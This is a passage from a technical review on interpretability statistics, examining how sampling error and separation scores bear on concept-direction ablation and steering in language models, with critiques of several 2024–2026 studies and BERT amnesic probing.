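### How a weak signal spoils the estimate of the direction

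So far, we have assumed that the researcher knows the right direction. In practice, the researcher estimates it from a limited number of examples, and a weak signal harms ablation most at this step.

Suppose there are n independent examples in each class. The estimated difference of means is the true difference, Δμ, plus an error, e. Each class average has an expected squared error equal to its total variance divided by n. If T is the average total variance of the two classes, the expected squared length of e is therefore 2T/n. In a space with many dimensions, e will usually be almost at right angles to Δμ, so

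cos² ≈ ‖Δμ‖² / (‖Δμ‖² + 2T/n) = S² / (S² + 2/n)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions. Ablating the estimated direction leaves √(1 − cos²) of the length of the true gap. With 250 examples per class, 2/n is 0.008, which gives these results:

| True S | Expected S on the examples used | Cosine with true direction | True gap left after ablation | Examples per class needed to leave only 10% |
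|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | about 0 | no true gap | – |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 87% | 79,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 67% | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 9% | 200 |

If the later layers respond only to the component along the true direction, the fraction of the output difference that ablation removes is the squared cosine between the ablated and true directions. That is 24% when S is 0.05, 56% when S is 0.1, and 99% when S is 1. A failed ablation at an S of 0.05 would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the ablated direction would be mostly noise.

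This error depends on S rather than d′. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally variable dimensions, the AUROC along the true direction was 0.98, but S was 0.095. A direction estimated from 250 examples per class would have an AUROC of about 0.94 on new texts, but ablating it would leave 69% of the gap. S is therefore a good guide to how many examples to use for a difference of means.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a signal-to-noise ratio equal to S²/2, which makes the same relationship simpler to state. The squared cosine exceeds one half when n, the number of examples per class, is greater than 1 divided by this ratio. For an S of 0.1, the ratio is 0.005, so this takes more than 200 examples per class.

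In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), Wenkmann and Garreau studied this sampling error for concept activation vectors, which are directions that separate examples of a concept from random examples. They proved that the variance of these directions falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models broadly agreed, and directions computed as a difference of means followed the rule most closely. The error also affects measurements of downstream sensitivity. One common measure is the share of inputs for which moving along the direction raises the model's score for a given class. They warn that this share could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5, which means no consistent effect, in the next.

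We can also check the formula against the results of Scherbakov and colleagues. Two directions from separate sets of examples should have a cosine of about S²/(S² + 2/n), without the square root. Their cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories per side imply an S of 0.40 to 0.47. The formula then predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories per side, which agrees with their results. Cosines can be much lower with other data. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), cosines between halves ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8.

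Braun found that directions from 100 pairs of prompts usually had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from all 500 pairs. This figure somewhat overstates their reliability, because the 100 pairs were among the 500. Even with no signal, the expected cosine would be about √(100/500) = 0.45.

### When the formula is too pessimistic or too optimistic

The formula assumes that the examples are independent and that the error spreads over many dimensions. If a few rogue dimensions hold most of the variance, as in GPT-2, the error lies mainly along them and its size varies a lot from sample to sample, so the formula is only a rough guide.

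Matched pairs can make the estimate much better than the formula suggests. If U and V are the activations of the two texts in a pair, then, as *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* notes,

Cov(U − V) = Cov(U) + Cov(V) − Cov(U, V) − Cov(V, U)

When two texts share a topic and a style, much of their variation is the same and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between paired texts is 0.8 in every coordinate, the squared error falls to a fifth, from 2T/n to 0.4T/n. With an S of 0.1 and 250 pairs, the cosine rises from 0.75 to 0.93, and the gap left after ablation falls from 67% to 37%. S stays the same because its denominator is computed without the pairing, so two datasets with equal S can give directions of very different quality.

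Henry used pairs of this kind, matched on topic and similar in style, so the figures in the table are probably too pessimistic for that work. But the pairs may not be independent. Fourteen language models wrote them, and about twelve contributed to any given topic. If each contributed one pair, 250 pairs would cover only about 21 topics. Errors that depend on the topic would then average out much more slowly than the formula assumes.

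### Why the test needs new examples

With no signal, S is still 0.09 in the table on the examples used, because two averages from limited samples always differ slightly. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they measure distances between patterns of brain activity. *Representational models* explains that noise makes these distances too large on average, because the noise terms are squared and summed.

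*Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a correction that computes the difference vector twice, from independent parts of the data, and takes the dot product of the two results. The errors are independent, so they average to zero instead of adding up. Dividing this dot product by T would give an estimate of S² that is centred on zero when there is no signal and can therefore be negative.

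Scores along the direction have a larger bias. Suppose the two classes are identical and activations vary equally in 2,304 dimensions. A difference of means from 250 examples per class would be noise, but on those same examples it would give a d′ of about 4.3 and an AUROC of 0.999. On new examples, the AUROC would be 0.5. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With effectively 50 dimensions, the AUROC on the original examples would still be about 0.67.

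Testing the ablation on the same examples used to estimate the direction is even worse. Ablating the estimated difference of means makes the two class averages exactly equal on those examples, so S at that layer drops to zero even if the direction is pure noise. For a concept with a true S of 0.05 and 250 independent examples per class, the ablation would look complete on those examples, but new texts would keep about 87% of the gap.

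## What happened when weak regions of separation were ablated?

Henry divides a model's layers into "concept allocation zones" and reports that ablation is effective even in the faintest ones. This is the most direct claim that ablation works where separation is weak, but whether the result supports it depends on what makes a zone faint and how Henry measured the effect.

### How a zone comes to be called gentle

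Henry computes S, the gap between the class means relative to the total spread, at every layer. S often has several peaks across the layers. Each zone contains one peak and runs from the low point before that peak to the low point after it. The first zone starts at the first layer and the last zone ends at the final layer, so every layer belongs to a zone. On average, a concept has 2.2 zones in a model.

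A peak counts only if its prominence, its height above the higher of the two neighbouring low points, is at least 0.5% of the highest S in the model. Henry also merges two zones if the dip between them is shallower than 3% of that maximum. Each zone then gets a score:

score = (prominence / S̄) × (1 + C/C̄) × √(width/N)

S̄ is the average of S over all layers, width is the number of layers in the zone, and N is the number of layers in the model. C is the coherence at the peak, and C̄ is the average coherence over all layers. Coherence is the share of the activations' variance along their largest principal component. Henry computes it from both classes together, so a high value may reflect variation unrelated to the concept.

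Zones are "major" if they score above 0.5, "strong" from 0.2 to 0.5, "moderate" from 0.05 to 0.2, and "gentle" below 0.05. For causation in OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model, Henry found a gentle zone that peaks at layer 1 (0.04), a major one at layer 4 (0.87), and a strong one at layer 23 (0.30).

A gentle zone is a small bump in the curve, and it can occur where the curve is already high. The score divides by S̄, so multiplying S by ten at every layer would leave every score unchanged. The table compares two invented concepts in a 36-layer model. Each zone is four layers wide and has average coherence, so the second and third factors are 2 and 1/3.

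| | Average S | S at the peak | Higher neighbouring low point | Prominence | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Gentle |
| Concept B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.67 | Major |

S is five times as high at the gentle peak as at the major one. For Gaussian classes, an S of 1.05 implies an AUROC of at least 0.77. Ablation can therefore succeed in a gentle zone even if the concept is not weakly encoded.

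### Ablating the gentle zones

*Concept Encoding Strategies Across 28 Transformers* (Henry, 2026) tested ablation on seven concepts in 28 base models, which had not been further trained as chat assistants. The paper counted an ablation as successful if it reduced separation by at least 20 percentage points. Ablation succeeded in 98% of gentle zones, compared with 28% of "peak-distal" layers, which lie more than three layers from any peak.

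The contrast depends heavily on the threshold. At 5 points, gentle zones passed only about 1.7 times as often as peak-distal layers. Lowering the threshold can only raise the gentle zones' 98% pass rate, so about 58% of peak-distal layers must have passed. At 50 points, gentle zones passed about 20 times as often, so at most 5% of peak-distal layers passed. Ablation therefore had at least a small effect on separation almost everywhere near a peak and in more than half of the layers far from one.

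Across all zones, ablation reduced separation by an average of 50% at the peaks, where S is by definition locally high, and 14% at peak-distal layers. Taken at face value, these averages suggest that ablation removes more separation where there is more of it, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that weak regions matter just as much. However, Henry warns that some gap is to be expected simply because the peaks have high separation and the peak-distal layers have low separation.

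The 98% figure has two other limitations. Henry used a permutation test to check how often gentle zones pass by chance, but ran it on only five of the 28 models and assumed the others would behave similarly. Henry also didn't test bumps below the 0.5% floor, so the results don't show whether ablation stops working when a bump is small enough.

### What reaches the last layer

Ablation removes the difference that S measures, so S necessarily falls at the ablated layer. Henry acknowledges this circularity and concludes that only the effect that reaches the final layer is informative.

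Even that effect can occur without any later layer using the direction, because additions to the residual stream persist. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 0) at the ablated layer, and later layers add a further difference of (1, 1) whether or not we ablate. The final difference is (2, 1), with length 2.24, without ablation and (1, 1), with length 1.41, after it. If the spread stays the same, S at the final layer falls by 37%, which passes the 20-point threshold.

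Ablation can also increase the final separation. If the later layers add (−2, 0) instead, the final gap is (−1, 0) without ablation and (−2, 0) with it, so S doubles. Henry found increases for 12 of 17 concepts in GPT-2 and 10 of 17 in GPT2-medium, but for none in a companion study's other 27 models. This pattern would occur if later layers partly cancel the ablated component, but Henry did not establish the cause.

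Henry offers one result as a check that avoids the circularity. Pythia-1.4B has two zones for the order of events in time, one peaking at layer 4 and the other at layer 12. Ablation reduced separation by 46.5% in the first and 77.5% in the second, each compared with the same zone before ablation. This check avoids comparing layers chosen for high separation with layers chosen for low separation. The result does not show that later layers use the direction. The zones also score 0.47 and 0.65, so neither is gentle.

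### The comparison with random directions

Ablating any direction might reduce separation a little, so Henry compared concept directions with random ones. The experiment used "geometric evolution maps", which record how a concept's direction changes from layer to layer within a zone. The directions at a zone's first and last layers had an average cosine of only 0.285. Estimation error accounts for little of this difference, since estimates at the same layer from separate halves of the examples had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven of the models. Henry took the direction from the zone's last layer and ablated it at the next layer, called the handoff layer, or at the model's final layer if the zone ended there.

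The 29 models and 17 concepts made 493 combinations. Henry left out 21 in which ablating the concept's direction did not reduce separation, most of them from the two smallest GPT-2 models. In the remaining 472, ablating the concept's direction reduced separation at the final layer by an average of 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for random directions. In every combination, ablating the concept's direction reduced separation more than ablating any of the ten random directions.

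Leaving out the 21 combinations where ablation failed raised the average. If they had all shown no change, the average over all 493 would be 63.5%, and the true figure is lower because some of them showed increases. The exclusions make little difference to the contrast with random directions, which is too large for them to explain.

The contrast is less informative than its size suggests. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/d of the squared length of the difference of means. For models with 512 to 5,120 numbers per activation, 1/d is between 0.02% and 0.2%, a range that includes the 0.07%. As Henry points out, the ratio between the two reductions therefore grows with the model's width and does not measure the strength of the effect.

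A direction made of noise could also pass this control. If we divided the texts into two groups at random and ablated the difference between their means, the separation between the groups would vanish at that layer, while ablating a random direction would still remove almost none of it. Some of the gap between the two ablations' effects would persist to the final layer, especially if the ablated layer were close to it. Henry did check whether choosing the layer and measuring the effect on the same texts had inflated the results. When he chose the layer using half of the pairs and did everything else with the other half, the handoff layer beat the separation peak in 112 of 134 cases, compared with 113 before. But he still computed the direction and measured its effect on the same half.

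The random-direction control therefore supports only the conclusion that the separation lies along the estimated direction rather than along arbitrary ones. Henry similarly presents the ablations as evidence about how to read a concept, not about how to change it.

### Zone score, depth and behaviour

A zone's score did not predict how much ablating it would reduce separation. Henry reports that ablating some shallow zones with higher scores had a negligible effect, while ablating some deep zones with lower scores reduced separation by about 30%.

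Depth may explain much of this, because an ablation near the end of the model leaves few layers to rebuild the concept before the measurement. In Pythia-6.9B, GPT2-XL and Qwen2.5-7B, Henry ablated every combination of zones for each concept with more than one zone. The deepest zone had the largest effect of any single zone in 40 of 42 cases. That zone always extends to the final layer, so the ablation is at or next to the layer where Henry measures the result.

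Depth also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of handoff layers. Ablating at the handoff layers reduced separation more than ablating at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations (69%). Henry then compared the handoff layers with other layers at a similar depth. At first, ablating at the handoff layers reduced separation more in 94.5% of these comparisons, but Henry had ablated an average of 2.57 handoff layers and only one control layer. With equal numbers of layers, the figure fell to 53.3%, which is no better than chance. The comparison between gentle zones and peak-distal layers needs a similar control for depth before anyone can attribute the difference to the zones themselves.

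Ablating more zones did not always remove more of the concept. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating all of a concept's zones together reduced separation more than ablating the best one alone in 13 of 16 cases. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT2-XL, it did so in none of 26 cases. Henry suggests that the first ablation changes the activations that reach later layers, so directions estimated from the unedited model no longer fit. *LEACE* avoids this problem by fitting its erasers layer by layer.

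Henry also describes a behavioural pilot, which ablated directions at a single layer and measured the effect on the model's next-token predictions. In 27 of 28 models, the effect was specific to the concept's direction, which is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a change in separation would be. However, any extra suppression of behaviour from ablating at separation peaks instead of matched control layers was within what chance would produce. The pilot therefore doesn't support choosing a layer for its high separation. It also doesn't show that weak layers work equally well, because a pilot could easily miss a modest difference, and this one compared peaks in general with control layers instead of testing gentle zones.

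### What the second version withdrew

Henry published the first versions of both papers in May 2026 and revised them in August. The first version reported that ablation was effective in 93% to 100% of gentle zones, based on 16 models. *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, Henry's post for general readers, described gentle zones as "causally active in 93–100% of ablation trials" without mentioning that the trials measured separation and not behaviour. The second version reports 98% across 28 models, which is within the earlier range. But it adds the circularity objection, the null result for peaks in the behavioural pilot, and the finding that zone scores do not track the effect of ablation.

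Henry had also published seven predictions before running the full validation. The first version counted one as supported and another as partly supported, while the second confirms none of them. One prediction concerned the order in which concepts form across the layers. The first version reported a median rank correlation of 0.473 between each model's order and the consensus order, but Henry got 0.05 when he recomputed it with the current method. The third paper finds a moderate correlation of 0.404 for a larger set of 17 concepts, so some tendency may exist, but it depends on the concepts and on how the main zone is chosen.

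The prediction that the middle of a zone would be the best place to ablate also failed in both versions. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the choice of layer made little difference once the concept had formed, but it mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. In the first version, Henry claimed that a concept's zones could be used to predict which pattern a model would follow. Henry withdrew this claim in the second version because it had not been tested on new models.

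The first version of the companion paper made a closely related claim, that ablating at the handoff layer removed 32.5 percentage points more separation than ablating at a layer of matched depth. Henry retracted this claim after the control with equal numbers of layers. The revision also no longer treats the ratio between concept and random directions as an effect size.

### Gemma-2, where a single direction was not enough

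The Gemma-2 models are a better test of weak encoding than the gentle zones. The Gemma-2 zones had scores in the strong range, but ablating one direction at the separation peak reduced separation by only 37% on average, compared with 50% across all models. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the estimated direction did not make the concepts harder to read from new texts. The readability score was 0.948 before and 0.95 after. In GPT-2, the same ablation reduced the score from 0.995 to 0.64.

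The concepts were clearly present in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on half of the pairs separated the other half with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.999, about as well as in GPT-2. But the cosine similarity between directions estimated from the two halves was only 0.62 to 0.90, compared with at least 0.96 in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B.

Henry models the agreement between two such estimates, each from n pairs, as

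cos(n) = 1 / (1 + c/n)

The constant c was about 49 for the median concept in Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 in GPT-2. If the examples are independent, the formula from the previous section gives c = 2/S², so the directions are about as hard to estimate as they would be with an S of 0.20 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.78 in GPT-2. By this measure, the concepts in Gemma-2-2B are weakly encoded, although a linear probe can read them almost perfectly.

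The same formula predicts that, with 250 pairs, ablating the estimated direction would leave about 40% of the true gap in Gemma-2-2B and 11% in GPT-2. Sampling error therefore explains part of the failure. The concepts were still as readable as before, presumably because the gap that was left lies in directions where activations vary little within each class, so a probe can still use it. This is consistent with Henry's measurements, in which the differences between paired texts spread over the equivalent of 20 to 78 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3 to 14 in other models.

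Patching in whole activations from other texts recovered the concept almost completely in Gemma-2. Patching does not require estimating a direction, so sampling error in that estimate cannot weaken it. It also transfers everything else in the activation, so the result is evidence that the layer carries the concept but does not identify the component responsible. The result is still a good reason not to treat the failed ablation as evidence that the concept has no causal effect.

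The first version of the companion paper drew a conclusion about Gemma-2's architecture from a pilot with seven concepts. Gemma-2 had the highest ratio between concept and random directions in that pilot, and Henry took this as a sign of unusually precise encoding. With 17 concepts, Gemma-2 had the lowest ratio of the four groups of models. Henry now rejects an architectural reading of either result because the direction is too poorly estimated.

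Henry estimates that Gemma-2-2B would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 to produce equally stable directions, and that the concepts slowest to stabilize, such as deception and agency, would need roughly 1,300 to 1,500 pairs each. Nobody has yet shown that ablation works in Gemma-2-2B with that many pairs. For other models, Henry recommends estimating the direction separately from two halves of the data before ablating it. If the two estimates disagree, Henry's advice is to collect more pairs, "not to conclude that the concept is weakly represented".

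## Does separation predict how well steering works?

Researchers have compared separation scores with steering far more often than with ablation. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that steering was much less reliable than it had appeared in early demonstrations. They tested contrastive activation addition, which adds the difference of means to the residual stream, on multiple-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour. Some behaviours were easy to steer, others hardly responded at any layer or strength, and for some the vector made the intended answer less likely. Success depended more on the behaviour than on the model, so later researchers looked for an explanation in the activations used to compute the vectors.

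### Separation and agreement in 36 datasets

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 such datasets on Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each question had one answer that matched a behaviour and one that didn't. They computed a difference of means at layer 13 from 250 questions, added it while the model answered 500 others, and recorded the change in the model's preference:

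m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

Vectors computed with each of the seven prompt formats raised m on average. But they lowered it for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector with no connection to the behaviour would lower m for about half of the questions.

Braun then compared d′ along the difference of means with three measures of success: the average change in m, the share of questions where m fell, and the dataset's rank by steerability. Steerability is the slope of the average m as the multiplier on the vector goes from −1.5 to 1.5. Datasets with a higher d′ did significantly better on all three. The least steerable datasets had heavily overlapping classes.

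Directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the activation difference for a single question and the difference of means for the whole dataset, also predicted success. In the most steerable datasets, a typical single difference was about twice as long as their average, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. Averaging shortens vectors this much only if they point in different directions. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, these ratios would correspond to a directional agreement of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

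Directional agreement is closely related to S. The earlier formula for the accuracy of an estimated direction, applied to a single pair (n = 1), gives

cos² ≈ S² / (S² + 2)

If the two activations in each pair vary independently, an agreement of 0.5 corresponds to an S of 0.82, and an agreement of 0.25 to an S of 0.37. The two predictors are therefore not independent evidence.

Braun concludes that the result also holds along the directions found by logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant. However, the thesis is inconsistent about the Fisher direction. The main text describes lower separation for less steerable datasets, while an appendix describes no significant change. The overfitting described earlier also affects this direction most, so the evidence is strongest for the difference of means.

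The comparison of prompt formats suggests that a researcher can raise the directional agreement for a behaviour without getting a better vector. Some formats added instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour in one prompt and discouraged it in the other. These additions increased directional agreement. When the prompts also stopped before the answer, vectors from only ten pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all the pairs. Yet no format clearly steered better than the rest, probably because every positive prompt contained the same added text, so its wording accounted for some of the agreement. The comparison may be unfair to these formats, since Braun tested every vector on questions in the plain format.

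### More models, and a relationship that is partly built in

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extended the comparison to 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Its signal-to-noise ratio, which equals S²/2, correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and directional agreement did so at 0.63 to 0.82. More elaborate measures of the shape of the two classes predicted steerability less well.

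To check whether the correlation arose only because some datasets or layers are easier than others in every respect, the researchers removed average differences between datasets and, separately, between layers. The correlation was still 0.74 in both cases. The rank correlation fell to 0.56 with the dataset control but stayed at 0.72 with the layer control. This is good evidence that S is also informative about which layer to steer within a dataset.

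However, part of the relationship follows from the definitions. For a small multiplier, the slope that defines steerability is approximately

∇f(h)·Δμ = ‖Δμ‖ × (∇f(h)·v)

where f(h) is now the preference m. S is the same length, ‖Δμ‖, divided by the spread. Suppose two concepts have the same spread and the same downstream sensitivity, but the gap between the class means is twice as long for the second. Its S is twice as high and its steerability is also twice as high, simply because the researcher pushes twice as far. To find out whether well-separated directions have more effect per unit of push, one would need to compare vectors of equal length.

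The study proposes instead that separation tracks how accurately the researcher has estimated the direction. In simulated activations with a known concept direction, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of other active features and unrelated to how much their directions overlapped. The simulation supports the earlier account of estimation error, but it contains no later layers, so it can't show that a model uses the direction.

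### A score that includes the path to the output

Billa took a different approach and used the model's own final step to score activations. The logit lens, a technique from a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, passes an activation from an intermediate layer directly to the step that scores the next token, skipping the layers in between. Billa's measure of linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which this gives the right answer:

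A(ℓ) = share of prompts where the highest entry of W·norm(h_ℓ) is the correct token

Here W is the matrix that scores the next token and norm is the model's final normalisation step. No training is involved.

The main test used 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. Most families had about 88 prompts per answer, written from the same few templates. Billa added the difference of means to the model's activations on prompts with the other answer and measured how much the target answer's probability rose. In Gemma-2-2B, accessibility for Europe and Asia peaked at 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 0.198. For ancient and modern, both figures were zero.

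The rank correlation across families between peak accessibility and the largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 in the five models. Many families had almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect, which makes a high correlation easy to get, so the table also gives the correlation for families with peak accessibility above 0.1.

| Model | All families | Families above 0.1 | Number above 0.1 |
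|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

In Pythia and Gemma, the correlations among families scoring above 0.1 are too low to be significant with so few families. For these two models, the score is good at identifying cases where steering won't work, but it may not rank the rest. It is also only useful for comparing similar tasks. Across a mixed set that included arithmetic, geography and analogies, the correlation was only 0.18.

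Unlike the ordinary separation scores, accessibility takes into account part of the path to the output. It is high only if applying the model's output matrix, W, to the activation already favours the right token. Adding a vector d near the end of the network changes the token scores by roughly W·norm(d), so the steering effect also depends on W. In Shafran and Geva's terms, accessibility measures something close to alignment, but not capacity or responsiveness.

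Accessibility can still fail to predict whether steering works. For odd and even numbers in Gemma-2-2B, it reached 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. When Billa applied the output matrix to the steering vector itself, more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above "odd". The vector's length was also only 13.9, compared with 38 to 149 for the listed families where steering had a noticeable effect.

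Billa also trained a small neural network to adjust each activation before the output step, and used the two scores to define three regimes:

- If both scores are low, the concept isn't yet present at that layer and no steering method should work.
- If the network succeeds but the logit lens fails, the concept is present but not aligned with the output, so steering with the difference of means should fail.
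- If accessibility is high, steering with the difference of means should work.

For geography prompts in Gemma-2-2B, such as "Paris is the capital of", the network reached 100% accuracy while accessibility never exceeded about 28%. For sequences such as days of the week, the network was 91% accurate at layer 5, but accessibility was zero until layer 18. At layer 13, the middle of the model, steering had almost no effect in any of the five mixed task families.

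Billa describes concepts in the second regime as nonlinearly encoded, but the logit lens tests only one linear reading, so a different linear probe might still read the same concept. Billa's probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but this may not mean much, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer. If the probe's task was to tell those from the rest, always guessing that a prompt didn't have the target answer would be 98% accurate. The regimes also have exceptions, such as the function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, which steered models well without being aligned with the output.

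Accessibility was much better than probe accuracy for choosing which layer to steer. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The layer with the highest accessibility was the best or nearly the best in four of the five task families. In the fifth, geography, it was the final layer, where steering did almost nothing. But always steering at the second-to-last layer would have achieved between 79% and 100% of the best effect without computing any score. Accessibility and steering effects both increase with depth, and controlling for depth reduced their correlation across layers from 0.78 (by rank) to 0.51.

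### Choosing a layer by separation

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could use d′ to choose which layer to steer for a given behaviour. They studied five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five steering strengths takes 110 runs for each behaviour and model. They compared the best layer from this search with the layer that had the highest d′, which takes five runs to test, and with the best of the three layers with the highest d′, which takes 15.

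| Activations used | Share of best gain at the highest-d′ layer | Share at the best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Written responses, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Written responses, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Written responses, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These are medians over combinations of behaviour and model, and some individual results were worse. For sycophancy in the Llama model, steering at the highest-d′ layer reduced accuracy from 86% to 82%. The comparison also has no control that picks a layer at random or always uses the same one. If many layers work about equally well, either method might achieve much of the same gain.

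In their results, three behaviours had a maximum d′ between about 5 and 10, and the other two, survival instinct and sycophancy, had a maximum between 1.7 and 2.5. In multiple choice, steering at the best layer raised accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points for the first three and 20 points for the other two. Part of this difference arises because the first three started with lower accuracy, averaging 43% compared with 61%. Steering still raised accuracy by up to 32 points for the less separated behaviours. But a d′ of 1.7 implies an AUROC of about 0.89, so they were poorly separated only in comparison with the others.

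Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that apparent failures of steering often come from using the wrong layer or strength. They searched for the best layer and strength for 20 concepts in three models, with 50 trials per search. A language model graded each steered response on coherence and on how well it expressed the concept. The researchers then restricted the search to the 15 layers where the activation differences, measured at the last token of the prompt, agreed most in direction.

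This restriction reduced the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average. But in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, the restriction made steering noticeably worse, by 10.8 points in the worst case. In most of these cases, the layers with high agreement before the response differed from those with high agreement during it.

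Robertson and colleagues also separated two reasons for low agreement. Prompts may disagree about the direction even for the same question, or they may agree on each question while the shared direction changes between questions. The researchers measured the second with granularity, the average cosine between differences for the same question divided by the average cosine over all pairs of differences. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.4, granularity is 2. Its correlation with the best steering score was −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that score. When the direction changes between questions, a single vector averages over the different directions, and more examples would not fix that.

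Their argument is relevant to the 36-dataset result because that result came from a single layer. A dataset with poor separation at layer 13 might separate and steer better at another layer. The argument is less convincing as an explanation for every failure, since Tan and colleagues searched over layers and steering strengths and still found behaviours they could not steer.

### A study that found no relationship

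*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours by steering Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15. The behaviours ranged from punctuation habits to personality traits and impressions of famous scientists, and GPT-4.1 graded how strongly the responses showed each one. The correlation between the gap in the examples and the steering score was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a correlation near 0.7 is very unlikely for this measure.

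However, the measure doesn't divide the gap by the spread, so it isn't a separation score. The paper also describes it in two ways, first as a difference in activations and later as a difference in how strongly the example texts expressed the trait, which wouldn't be a measure of activations. The choice of strengths could also have hidden a relationship. Bas and Novak found that trait expression rose at low strengths and then declined as responses became incoherent. A longer vector reaches both the peak and the decline at a lower multiplier, so averaging over many multipliers could cancel any advantage it has.

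They also found that steering improved as they added examples, even though the raw gap shrank. This fits the earlier account of estimation error. With few examples, much of the apparent gap is noise, so the raw gap can look largest when the direction is least accurate.

The type of behaviour mattered more than the gap. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly above the 87.9 from asking the same model to adopt the trait. For public figures, steering scored 51.4, while asking the model to imitate them scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. No separation score would show this limit, because texts by or about Marie Curie, for example, may be very easy to tell from other texts.

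### From steering to ablation

In the earlier illustration with one direction and a linear output, a score that predicts steering should predict ablation equally well, because adding the full difference of means to texts without the concept changes their output by the same amount that ablation removes. If real models are similar enough to this illustration, the steering results give some reason to expect ablation to work better on well-separated directions.

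Strong steering is very different from directional ablation, which removes only the component that is already there. Hundia and colleagues used multipliers of up to 10. With a d′ of 2, a multiplier of 10 moves an activation by 20 within-class standard deviations, to a value the model would almost never produce by itself.

Ablating a direction works only if the model has no sufficient substitute for it, such as the same information encoded elsewhere. A steering vector works if later layers respond to it, even when such substitutes exist. None of the scores in these studies measures how many substitutes a model has.

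The best layer may also differ between steering and ablation. Accessibility is a reason to steer near the output, where changing an activation quickly affects the output token. But in Jiang's bracket-depth experiments, ablation did the most damage four layers before the end.

Multiple-choice questions can inflate both the separation score and the steering effect. The researchers usually take activations at the answer token. If most of the matching answers in a dataset are "Yes", the difference of means is partly a direction for "Yes" against "No". This direction separates the examples well and directly raises the score of the matching answer, even if it has little to do with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that biases of this kind explained much of the variation between individual questions. Ablating such a direction might change which answer the model picks without changing how it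 behaves when it writes freely.

Hundia and colleagues found one sign that multiple-choice results may not carry over to written responses. After steering, they checked whether an answer's activation lay on the positive side of the midpoint between the class means. In multiple-choice tests of the three well-separated behaviours, this check almost perfectly identified the answers that showed the behaviour. In written responses, the check gave inconsistent results, though d′ was still useful for choosing layers.

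Failed steering, like failed ablation, is hard to interpret when separation is low, because the estimated direction may be mostly noise. In the earlier example with a true S of 0.05 and 250 examples per class, steering along the estimated direction would have about half the effect of steering equally far along the true direction. Low separation is therefore a good reason to expect little from that vector, but a better estimate of the same direction might work.

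## Does separation predict how much behaviour changes after ablation?

In several older experiments, researchers measured how well they could read a property from a network and how much damage removing it caused. They found at most a weak relationship between the two, but they could easily have missed a stronger one because of how they designed the experiments.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the method that Jiang later applied to small networks. They trained linear probes on BERT's last-layer activations to read six properties of each word. They then removed each property with iterative nullspace projection and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT could see the word it was predicting, so its accuracy before they removed anything was 94%.

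| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (subject, object and so on) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
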